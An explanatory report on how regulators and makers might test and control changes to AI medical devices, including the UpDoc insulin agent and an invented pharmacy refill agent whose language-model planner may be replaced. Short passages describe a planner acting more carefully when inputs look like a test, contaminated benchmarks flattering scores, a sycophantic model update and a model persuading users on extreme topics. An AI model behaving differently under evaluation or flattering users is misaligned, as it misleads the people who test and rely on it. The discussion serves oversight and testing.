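Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers called this a possible "missed opportunity". They found that makers with little experience could obtain plans as well as those with a lot, and concluded that some barrier remained unidentified. Makers may be deterred partly by the cost of preparing a plan, and partly because listing a change makes it harder to argue later that the change was minor.

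*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers a longer period, up to April 2026, and finds 170 devices with plans across all medical specialties. That total appears to include devices without AI, since only 34 of the 37 radiology devices with plans used AI. Those 34 are about 4% of the 870 radiology AI devices on the FDA's list. Use is growing, though. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025.

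Most of the changes in these 34 plans involve retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or optimising an algorithm. Makers of other devices have used plans for even more clearly defined changes. *PCCPs*, a guide by the consultancy Innolitics, mentions adding genetic variants to a laboratory test and updating breakpoints, the thresholds at which a laboratory reports that bacteria resist an antibiotic. In both cases, the maker knows what kind of item it will add or alter, even if it doesn't yet know the specific variant or threshold.

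Customers have difficulty learning what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the plans had a public description covering all four elements they looked for: the changes, the protocol, the way of notifying users and the impact assessment. On the radiology review's eight-point scale for public documentation, scores ranged from zero to eight and averaged five. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database conflicted with the device's own summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand. No public summary included continuous monitoring or a defined level of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital can't check this from the public record.

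### UpDoc: a conversational agent in front of a dosing rule

UpDoc, an insulin product for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the closest real case to a governed system with a plan. The company submitted it on September 29, 2025, and the FDA cleared it on December 23. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a web portal for clinicians, an app for patients, and a cloud application that contains a conversation service (the UpDoc Agent) and a clinical service.

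The clinician uses the portal to enter the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the patient's glucose targets, and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports meals, insulin taken, readings, and symptoms by talking to the agent or typing. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, the software can't change the dose by more than 20% at a time.

The UpDoc Agent collects information and passes on instructions, while the refill agent's planner also proposes what to do. But both turn a patient's words into data that fixed rules then act on, so they can fail in similar ways.

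UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator made by Hygieia. Both products calculate the next dose from recent readings, the current dose and a target. But patients using d-Nav enter data on a keypad or transfer readings from a meter, and it has no chat or voice interface. UpDoc also records symptoms but doesn't interpret or diagnose them, according to its maker's summary in FDA's clearance file. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's protocol covers, UpDoc follows the protocol, which may mean changing the dose. For any other symptom, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

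The company tested the software and its cybersecurity, and ran human factors studies in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks. It did no clinical testing. The patients had varying levels of experience with technology and with managing diabetes. The FDA concluded that users could operate the product without errors that would compromise safety. The decision summary doesn't report how many people took part or how often the agent recorded something incorrectly.

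The lack of a clinical trial is easier to justify for the dosing than for the conversation, because the clinician chooses the dosing rule, engineers can check the arithmetic, and d-Nav already worked in much the same way. But d-Nav provides little evidence about how accurately an agent records what patients tell it. The public evidence on that is the human factors studies, which tested the agent as it was in 2025.

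For UpDoc's change plan, the decision summary announces six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's own summary also gives five:

1. Adjusting default settings and clinical definitions, such as the target range for fasting glucose or the symptoms that the system recognises as signs of low blood sugar.
2. Adding newly approved insulins and updating dose ranges to match clinical guidelines.
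3. Adding dosing features, such as corrections before meals.
4. Improving the interface, including translation of the app and its instructions into languages such as Spanish and Mandarin.
5. Accepting existing types of data in new ways, for example from another glucose monitor or by voice command.

Every change must "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic without altering core clinical decision-making". Deterministic logic always gives the same dose for the same inputs. An updated version must also pass all its automated tests. Data that the app imports from another source must exactly match what a patient would have typed in, and no errors in converting units are allowed.

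Some of the categories allow the company to translate the app into Spanish and add voice commands. These changes come close to replacing the conversational agent's model, but no category explicitly covers a new one.

The decision summary doesn't mention a language model, but on June 25, 2026, the company announced what it described as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. The company's full submission isn't public, so outsiders can't infer from this omission what the FDA knew about the model or whether the complete plan has terms for replacing it. A clinic reading the public record also can't tell which model the FDA's decision covered, or whether the company has changed it since.

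### Correct arithmetic on a wrong reading

UpDoc's plan protects the dosing logic very strictly, but a dosing rule can be no more accurate than the readings it receives. Take an invented rule that raises a patient's insulin by 10% when the average of three fasting readings is above 130. A patient who takes 30 units has readings of 118, 122 and 120, so the average is 120 and the dose should stay the same. But she reports the first reading by voice, and the agent hears "one eighty" instead of "one eighteen":

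(180 + 122 + 120) / 3 ≈ 141

The rule now raises her dose to 33 units, although her blood sugar was already on target. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low. The software followed its dosing logic correctly, and because that logic is deterministic, it will give the same wrong answer every time it receives the same wrong number. The 20% limit restricts the size of any single mistake but can't detect one.

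Symptoms are harder to capture than numbers. Suppose the patient says, "I was a bit wobbly before breakfast, but I'm fine now." Shakiness can be a sign of low blood sugar. If the agent records it, UpDoc follows the clinician's protocol or locks, but if the agent records no symptoms because the patient is "fine now", UpDoc does neither. The refill agent's "no new symptoms" box has the same problem, and UpDoc is already on the market.

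The plan's requirement that imported data match exactly would work well for some of the agent's job. A tester could play recordings of patients reading out numbers and check that the agent stores each one correctly, then repeat the test with any replacement model. But exact matching doesn't work when a patient describes a symptom as feeling "a bit wobbly". Someone has to decide which phrases count as symptoms, collect enough examples in enough accents and dialects, and decide how many misses to allow, because no model will catch them all.

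UpDoc can reduce the danger by letting patients type their readings or connect a meter, and by having the clinician review repeated dose reductions. An agent could also read each number back and ask the patient to confirm it, though the public documents don't describe such a step. Confirmation would help with "one eighteen" but much less with a symptom the agent never recognised.

### Changes that a maker can describe and test beforehand

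Dosing logic isn't necessarily the hardest part of an insulin product to approve in advance. Glucommander, another insulin product, recommends doses to hospital staff, who can accept, alter or ignore them. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Glucommander describes a plan with seven changes, several of which alter how the product calculates doses. One adjusts the dose for a patient's nutrition. The maker will test the new calculation at its limits and confirm that the existing functions work as before when it is off. The maker will also apply the calculation to old patient records and have independent specialists judge sample cases without knowing which version produced them.

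The old records show only what happened after the doses patients received, so the maker has to estimate what would have followed a different dose. Still, the FDA could see what kind of rule the maker wanted to add and how the maker would test it. Although dosing errors can kill, a change to a dosing formula fits a plan better than a change to the agent that chats with the patient, because engineers can write the formula down.

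Makers can plan changes to learned models too. Fibresolve is an AI device for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that Fibresolve's maker carried out under an authorised plan. The retrained model had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also checked that the new version wasn't meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

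When the FDA authorised that plan, nobody could have predicted the new model's weights. The maker could still describe the change in advance because the device's task stayed the same and each test patient had a diagnosis to compare with the model's answer. The refill agent's yearly retraining could fit this pattern if pharmacists agreed on the right decision for a large enough set of requests. It would be harder to plan for mistakes that nobody had thought to include in the set.

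A predetermined change control plan suits a switch to another supplier's planner less well than it suits retraining. Section 515C allows the switch as long as the device keeps its intended use and remains substantially equivalent to its predicate. But the FDA wants to know how the maker will train the new version, on what data, and how it will keep test cases out of the training data. A company that rents its planner may not be able to answer these questions about a model its supplier hasn't built yet. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses, or unrestricted model replacement".

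That wording does not rule out replacing the planner under restrictions, and a governed system already has some of those restrictions. The refill agent's maker could promise that any new planner would propose the same three actions, fill in the same fields, and work behind the same permission layer. It could describe these limits today and test them exactly. The maker would also have to define acceptable judgement before anyone had seen the new model. It would need to decide how many messages like the one about swollen lips to include in the test, and how many the planner could miss and still be installed.

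## What should a replacement planner have to show before it is used?

The refill agent's maker can check most of the fixed part exactly, but it can only estimate how good a new planner's judgement is from a sample of cases. It has to choose the cases, decide how many are enough and set a pass mark before it sees the results. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, contains the most detailed official thinking on how to do this for products built on language models.

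The FDA's discussion paper is not binding. The agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy in it, and leaves open whether current law would allow the approaches it discusses. The FDA asked for comments by October 19. According to Covington's law firm briefing, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices took years to become guidance, and in the meantime the agency began authorising change plans in 2020. Policy on generative AI may also develop through individual clearances.

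### How much evidence a planner needs

In the paper, the FDA places each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts. From least to most independent, a function can give information and leave the decision to the user, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act fully autonomously. The other axis measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. A function that ranks high on both would need the most evidence.

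Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the insulin advice less directive. When software acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

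The refill agent belongs at the autonomous end of the grid because the executor sends most renewals without anyone's approval. How severe an error can be depends on the drug, and the permission layer's list determines which drugs the agent can renew. A new planner can take the same actions with the same drugs, so replacing the planner doesn't move the agent on the grid. This is a reason to require the same evidence for every replacement, even one the supplier calls a small upgrade.

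The grid doesn't show how much evidence that is. Covington notes that the FDA sets no level of testing for any part of it and doesn't relate it to the three existing risk classes for devices. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also suggests that functions for patients may carry more risk than functions for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, supports the grid but argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the risk depends on what comes between the output and the treatment, not on who reads the output.

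The Chamber also warns that makers may design products around the grid's boundaries. The refill agent's maker could have a pharmacist click "approve" on every renewal and then describe the agent as supervised. If the pharmacist had four seconds for each renewal, the agent's position on the grid would change without making patients any safer.

### Testing the product and not the model

The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not the foundation model alone. The law firm WSGR explains that a model's own benchmark scores are unlikely to establish that a product built on it works, because prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails and the user interface all affect how a device performs. Yu and colleagues' grading experiment supports this, since the effect of an upgrade depended on the instructions.

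The pharmacy should therefore test a new planner with its own instructions, drug guideline, stored notes and permission layer in place. It should also record what the planner proposes before the permission layer intervenes. Otherwise, a planner that keeps proposing unlisted drugs could look as good as one that never does.

The FDA lists ten elements that a maker might test, depending on the product's use and risk. The examples in this table are invented.

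| Element | Example for the refill agent | What the fixed part contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Refers the patient with swollen lips, but not everyone else | Nothing, unless a fixed question covers the symptom |
| Staying within scope | Declines to advise on painkillers, but doesn't refuse ordinary refills | Blocks forbidden actions, not forbidden advice |
| Calibration and deferral | Refers a case when the message is ambiguous | Nothing |
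| Clinical knowledge | Takes account of a new drug that interacts with lisinopril | Can block interactions that appear in the pharmacy's record |
| Gathering information | Asks for a missing blood pressure reading | Can reject an empty field |
| Quantities and measurements | Converts units correctly and questions an impossible reading | Checks the dose and number of days |
| Communication | Explains a refusal in words the patient understands | Nothing |
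| Robustness | Makes the same decision when the patient rewords the message | Gives the same verdict on the same proposal |
| Performance across groups | Reads messages from second-language speakers equally well | Nothing |
| Agentic competence | Notices a failed tool call and plans within its limits | Enforces the limits and any stop for human approval |

The last element, which applies only to agents, covers planning within safe limits, recognising tool errors, and stopping for a person before an irreversible step. In a governed system, the fixed part can enforce the limits and the stop, so the test of the planner can focus on tool errors. For example, if the allergy database times out and returns nothing, a planner that misses the error may treat the empty result as "no allergies" and propose a renewal that passes every rule.

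Too much caution also counts as failure. The FDA would look for needless escalation and refusals of legitimate requests, as well as missed danger. An approver who measured only wrong renewals would give a perfect score to a planner that referred every patient to a pharmacist.

The maker would set the methods and pass marks in advance, and the experts who grade the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The same would apply to a language model used as a grader. Innolitics, which sells such testing, has long argued for model graders and suggests that people label 1,000 cases so that a model can grade the other 9,000.

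That saves a lot of work, but the refill agent makes errors so rarely that the grader has to be very accurate. Suppose a model grader wrongly flags 0.5% of correct renewals. In 10,000 cases it would raise about 50 false alarms, while a planner with an error rate of 0.1% would make ten mistakes. Pharmacists would have to check every flag, and enough unflagged cases to estimate how many mistakes the grader misses.

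A pass mark also needs a standard to compare the planner with. The FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). That makes sense for a first approval but could be too lenient for a replacement. If a typical pharmacist wrongly renewed 0.3% of requests, a new planner that wrongly renewed 0.2% would pass, even if the planner it replaced wrongly renewed only 0.1%. The planner already in use is a better standard. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a regulatory consultant at a law firm complains that the FDA never explains how makers should derive their pass marks, which she thinks it should have settled before discussing methods.

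### Five kinds of clinical evidence

Benchmarks may not reveal how a product performs with real users, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in increasing order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the new planner on real requests from the past.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The new planner receives live requests, but the maker only records its proposals.
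3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients, so the maker knows what each one should have reported.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Pharmacists judge the planner's decisions on real cases, sometimes without knowing who or what made them.
5. **Prospective study.** The planner handles real requests under a study plan, and researchers follow the results. They may assign patients to the old or new planner at random.

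The FDA doesn't expect every product to need a prospective study. Lenz finds all five reasonable and familiar from other devices, but expects the number of cases and the statistics to be difficult. The FDA asks for advice on both.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the pharmacy tests a new planner on *n* independent requests and finds no wrong renewals. If the planner's true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.999^*n*. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the pharmacy needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

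0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ 2,995

The replacement planner needs to handle about 3,000 cases without a wrong renewal. The requests must be independent, so running 300 messages ten times each doesn't count as 3,000 cases. Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether the planner is consistent.

The agent receives 3,000 requests in three days. The present planner, with its error rate of 0.1%, would make at least one mistake in that many requests, and so fail the test, 95% of the time. A planner with half that error rate would still fail 78% of the time. A pharmacy that insisted on this test would reject most planners that were better than its present one.

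It could instead compare the two planners directly. Let *p*₁ be the old planner's error rate and *p*₂ the new one's. The usual formula for the number of cases per planner is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

In a two-sided test, the 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the planners are equally good. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₂ = 0.002, *n* is about 23,500, and even then the pharmacy would miss a doubling of wrong renewals one time in five.

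The invented agent receives 23,500 requests in about three and a half weeks. At the 257 requests a month that Doctronic reported in Utah, receiving that many would take more than seven and a half years, and both planners would be obsolete by then.

Grading also takes work, because someone has to decide whether each renewal was right. The pharmacy can avoid most of this work by giving both planners the same 23,500 requests. Where they make the same proposal, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. Their proposals are structured data, so a program can find the differences. If the planners disagree on 2% of requests, pharmacists need to read only 470 cases instead of 47,000. Reading only these cases shows which planner is better but not how often either is wrong, because it leaves out the mistakes they share.

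### Severe errors that are too rare to count

Even a large random sample isn't enough, because it can miss rare cases like the patient with swollen lips. Suppose one request in 50,000 mentions such a reaction. A random sample of 23,500 requests would have a 62% chance of including none of these, so a planner that missed every one of them would probably score the same as one that caught them all.

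The pharmacy can deal with this danger by testing it separately. It could collect or write 300 messages that mention swelling in different ways, such as halfway through a complaint about delivery, in poor English, or as "my face was a bit puffy". If the planner catches all 300, its miss rate on messages like these is below 1% with 95% confidence. Multiplying gives the rate of harm:

1/50,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 5 million requests

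At 1,000 requests a day, that is about one wrong renewal of this kind every 14 years. A random sample would have to be impractically large to establish a rate that low.

The calculation covers only one danger, though, and it depends on guesses about how often patients report swelling and whether the written messages resemble what patients really write. Special cases can include only what someone thought of, so the pharmacy still needs random cases to find the kinds of mistake nobody expected. For the worst dangers, a fixed question that bypasses the planner is still safer.

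### Small losses that add up

No test can show that two planners have exactly the same error rate, so the maker chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in error rate it will accept from a replacement. Suppose both planners have a true error rate of 0.1%. The pharmacy wants an 80% chance of confirming that the new planner is worse by less than the margin, and will accept a 2.5% risk of approving one that is worse by the full margin. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, it needs about 15,700 cases per planner. Halving the margin raises this to about 63,000.

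A wide margin therefore requires much less testing, but it lets small losses add up faster. If the margin is 0.1 percentage points and each planner is compared only with the one before, five replacements could all pass their tests and still raise the error rate from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether it would also happen to AI devices that makers update without a new review. They expected the danger to be greater for software because new versions are much easier to produce than new drugs.

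They simulated a device that sorts patients into those with a disease and those without. They measured its sensitivity and specificity, as Fibresolve's maker did. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than five percentage points on either measure and improved on at least one. They then compared six policies for approving updates:

- **Fixed** keeps the original model for ever.
- **Blind** approves everything.
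- **Reset** compares each update with the last approved version.
- **Baseline** compares each update with the original.
- **BAC** compares each update with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time.
- **BABR** makes the same comparisons, but limits bad approvals in proportion to proven improvements, so a maker whose updates are clearly better gets more room.

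In one simulation, the updates got steadily worse, though each was acceptable compared with its predecessor. One update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the next did the reverse, so both measures fell by 1.25 points every two updates. In another simulation, the updates improved at first, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved model over 50 runs.

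| Policy | After steady decline | After rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Useless as a test | 71.1% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Under steady decline, Reset accepted about nine updates and lost more than seven points of sensitivity, although its margin was five points. The margin limited the loss from each update but not the total, because each approval lowered the standard for the next. Comparing every update with the original prevents this, because all updates then share a single allowance, however many the maker proposes. Baseline, which does this, lost less than one point.

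But the original is a poor standard once the product has improved. In the second simulation, sensitivity started at about 70% and rose well above that. Under Baseline it then fell again, because even a much worse update still compared well with the original. Baseline approved about 42 updates, while Reset approved fewer than three. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because they required an update to be acceptable compared with both the original and the best earlier version.

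Strict policies can lower average performance. When Feng and colleagues simulated updates that each brought a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 79.0% over time under Blind and about 75.5% under BAC and BABR, which took longer to accept good models. A policy also has to count every attempt, because repeated testing makes it more likely that an unacceptable planner will pass. If a maker tries 20 unacceptable planners on a test that wrongly passes 5% of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

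The policies also depend on the assumption that a better model stays better. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of models change over time, BAC did worse on average than never updating (68.7% against 71.2%). *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that still limit errors when the data shift. A pharmacy's data will shift whenever it adds a drug, opens a branch or starts accepting messages from an app.

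These results come from simulations of a simple classifier, and a margin of five percentage points would be far too large for an agent that errs once in 1,000 requests. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those numbers. A pharmacy that expects to replace its planner every few months should test each new one against every planner it has approved, so it must keep the old planners, or at least their answers. Feng and colleagues also suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between, because they found no automatic policy that could limit errors indefinitely and still accept good updates quickly.

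### Trying the planner on live requests

A governed system is well suited to shadow deployment, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes as running a device in a live workflow without affecting patients' care. The pharmacy would send each incoming message to both planners. The old planner's proposals would go through the permission layer to the executor as usual, while the new planner's would go to a copy of the permission layer, which would record its decisions and forward nothing. Because only the executor holds the credentials, the new planner couldn't issue a renewal by accident.

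A shadow test uses today's patients, including any who write about a new drug or a current shortage, so it avoids the main weakness of old records. But those patients are talking to the old planner. If the new one would have asked, "Has your face or mouth swollen at all?", they never see the question or answer it. The test also can't show whether pharmacists would trust the new planner's summaries too much. The Chamber asked the FDA for examples of when shadow testing is enough. The refill agent's first decision on a message is a good candidate, unlike a long conversation with a patient.

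The next step is staged release, in which the new planner handles a small share of real requests before it handles them all. If the pharmacy gave it 5% of requests, or 50 a day, a planner with an error rate of 5% would make two or three wrong renewals a day, and reviewers would soon notice. A planner with an error rate of 0.2% would make one every ten days. The pharmacy would need 23,500 cases to distinguish that planner from the old one, which would take 470 days at 50 a day. Staged release limits the damage from a bad planner, but it can't replace the larger comparison.

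Utah's newer prescribing pilot reduces doctors' review in stages. In October 2026, the state allowed an AI service from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of creams and similar treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the service issues it. For the next 400 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

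These numbers suit a low-risk treatment, but they can reveal only frequent errors. If doctors found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 0.6% if they found none in the first 500 (both with 95% confidence). If the service made an average of one error per 1,000 prescriptions, there would be a 61% chance that doctors saw no errors before the weekly samples began.

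It is unclear whether a new model would send Nolla back to the first stage. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow an attached safety protocol, which can be changed only with the written consent of all the parties. If the protocol ties the stages to a particular model, the state can veto a swap. If the stages depend only on the number of patients, Nolla could replace the model after the 500th patient without any doctor having to see the new model's prescriptions before patients did.

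Restarting the count would add little work here, since the first stage covers only 100 patients. It would also help to say what happens if the new model does badly. Doctronic's plan, in its agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy, lists what doctors and the company will measure in each stage, including how often the doctors agree with the AI, but the list has no pass marks. A stage ends when enough patients have gone through it, so a planner can't fail it.

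### Tests that flatter the planner

A planner may score well on a test because it was trained on the questions. Foundation models train on so much text that it can include public benchmarks and their answers. Innolitics reports that the FDA lists this contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks, along with saturation, where every model scores too high for the test to distinguish between them, and cases that don't represent real patients.

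Suppose a new planner has memorised the answers to 30% of the test cases and makes wrong renewals in 0.2% of the rest. Its measured rate would be

0.7 × 0.2% = 0.14%

The rate would be 0.2% with real patients, because the planner has not memorised any of their messages. Test cases from the pharmacy's own records are less likely than a public benchmark to be in the planner's training data, but they can still end up there. If the pharmacy retrains the planner on a year of corrections, those corrections may include some of the test cases. If it sends the test to a rented model, the supplier may keep the messages and train on them unless the contract forbids it.

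WSGR notes that the FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test data hidden from both the maker and the model's developer. The pharmacy could also test the planner on requests that arrived after the supplier finished training the model. But fresh cases make it harder to detect gradual decline, because scores on this year's requests aren't comparable with scores on last year's. The pharmacy can solve this by running the original planner on the fresh cases too. If it no longer has that planner, it has only the old test and its recorded answers, which become less trustworthy with every new model that may have been trained on them.

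Even on fresh cases, a model may behave differently when something marks the situation as a test. Messages written for tests tend to have tidy grammar, one symptom each and patients named Jane Doe. A planner might handle them more carefully than ordinary requests, even without any intention to deceive. Training could produce this difference because it rewards models on material that looks like an exam. Asking the planner about the difference wouldn't help, as Kang and colleagues' experiment showed.

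Shadow deployment offers a partial check, because the new planner receives the same messages as the working planner, with nothing to identify them as a trial. The pharmacy can mix some of the swelling messages it has written into the live ones and compare the planner's score on them with its score on the same kind of message in the formal test. If the planner catches 99% in the test and 90% among live requests, the lower figure is the one to use. The trial is harder to disguise from an agent that works in many steps, because its questions get no reply and its actions have no effect.

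## What happens when an outside supplier changes the planner?

If the refill agent's maker rents the planner over the internet, the supplier can change it the day after the maker finishes testing it. The permission layer can't detect the change, so the maker needs another way to notice it before deciding which tests to repeat.

### How a rented planner changes

A customer picks a model by sending its name with each request. Suppliers generally offer a short name, which they move to newer versions over time, and a longer name with a date or number, which is meant to stay with one version. A pharmacy that uses the short name gets each new version automatically.

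Longer names are safer, but a supplier can still redirect them to a different version. When Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on May 6, 2025, it redirected requests for the March 25 preview to the new one and told developers that they didn't need to act. A pharmacy that had tested the March version and put its dated name in the settings would then have been running the May version, which, in the experiment described earlier, very often tried to persuade users on extreme topics. Both versions were previews, and suppliers make stronger promises about finished releases.

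Those promises end when the supplier retires the version. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave three months' notice in April 2025 that it would withdraw the GPT-4.5 preview. Google's cloud service for businesses listed finished versions of Gemini with retirement dates about a year after release. Anthropic also promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models, but that doesn't help a customer who can't run them.

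Sixty days' notice of a planner's retirement is short for a regulated product, because the maker must notify the FDA 90 days before a planner swap that needs a new 510(k). Even a maker that filed the day it learned of the retirement would have no cleared planner for at least 30 days.

The supplier can also change the software around the model without changing the model itself. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that an outside model can influence what a device refuses to do, which content policies it follows and how it formats its output. If the supplier tightens a filter against drug misuse, a patient who writes that she took two tablets by mistake might get a standard refusal instead of the referral to a pharmacist she would have received before.

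Even the hardware that runs the planner can change a decision. A language model adds up many numbers to score each possible next word, and computers round as they add. On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. Different chips may add in a different order, and suppliers often save money by storing weights with fewer digits, a practice called quantisation. The effect is usually harmless, but if the planner scores "renew" and "refer" almost equally, rounding can determine which one it proposes.

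*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in Anthropic's serving systems that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to wrongly configured servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the third, a mismatch in numerical precision sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting. Customers who had specified a model version weren't protected, because they still received that version through the faulty systems.

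### What each remedy can prove

Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed model versions and notice of changes with their supplier. Fixing the version takes little effort and prevents the most obvious unexpected changes, but it is evidence only of which model the pharmacy requested. The supplier's reply usually repeats the model's name, but this is an unverified claim by the supplier and doesn't cover filters or hardware.

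Hall Render suggests that companies review their contract terms on versions, update notices, audit rights, incident response and contingency plans. But a supplier can announce only the changes it knows about, and Anthropic took weeks to find the faults in its system. A supplier may also misjudge which changes matter, as OpenAI did when it expected the effect of its sycophantic update to be too subtle to announce. A useful clause would therefore list the kinds of change that always require notice, such as new weights, new standing instructions, altered filters and lower precision, rather than let the supplier decide which changes are "material".

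The pharmacy has the strongest evidence that the planner hasn't changed when it runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, on its own machines. Each time the software starts, the pharmacy can compute the weight file's digest and compare it with the digest of the copy it tested. If the two match, the weights are the same. The pharmacy also controls the instructions and filters, and it can record the chips and software that affect rounding. But it has to pay for the hardware, keep it secure and find its own fixes when something goes wrong.

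An operator who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company loses much of this benefit. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

A local copy also removes the supplier's power to alter the planner, a power that one American court has accepted as a security risk. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models posed such a risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different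 law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

A pharmacy that keeps renting could ask for signed records. The supplier would list the model's digest, instructions and settings in a short statement and sign it with a cryptographic key. Anyone could check that the statement came from the supplier and hadn't been altered, but the supplier could still have signed a statement about one model while serving another. Some chips partly address this by measuring the software they load and signing the measurement with a key built into the hardware, so the customer relies on the chipmaker and not only on the supplier. The measurement must include the weights and the filters, and the signature must cover the machine that handled the pharmacy's request. Even then, a signed record identifies the planner but doesn't show that it makes good decisions.

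### Asking the same questions again

The pharmacy can check for changes itself by periodically sending the planner the same test requests. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly test would be enough to catch a cloud supplier's unexpected changes to a model. Detecting a doubling of wrong renewals takes about 23,500 cases, so rerunning the approval test each night would be a poor way to do it. The pharmacy would need far fewer cases to detect that the planner has changed at all.

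*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets the problem up as a choice between two hypotheses. Let θ₀ be the model's weights when the customer first records its answers, and θ₁ its weights at a later check:

*H*₀: θ₀ = θ₁ (no change)  
*H*₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁ (a change)

The customer sees only the model's answers. It wants few false alarms, few missed changes and few queries, since it pays for the queries at every check. Changes that might trigger an alarm include fine-tuning, quantisation, further reinforcement learning and a new system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives first).

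The difficulty is that a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions even when nobody has touched it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin deal with this by comparing whole sets of answers. They collect one set from the service and another from a reference copy, then measure how similar the answers are to one another. Their statistic is

average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the sets

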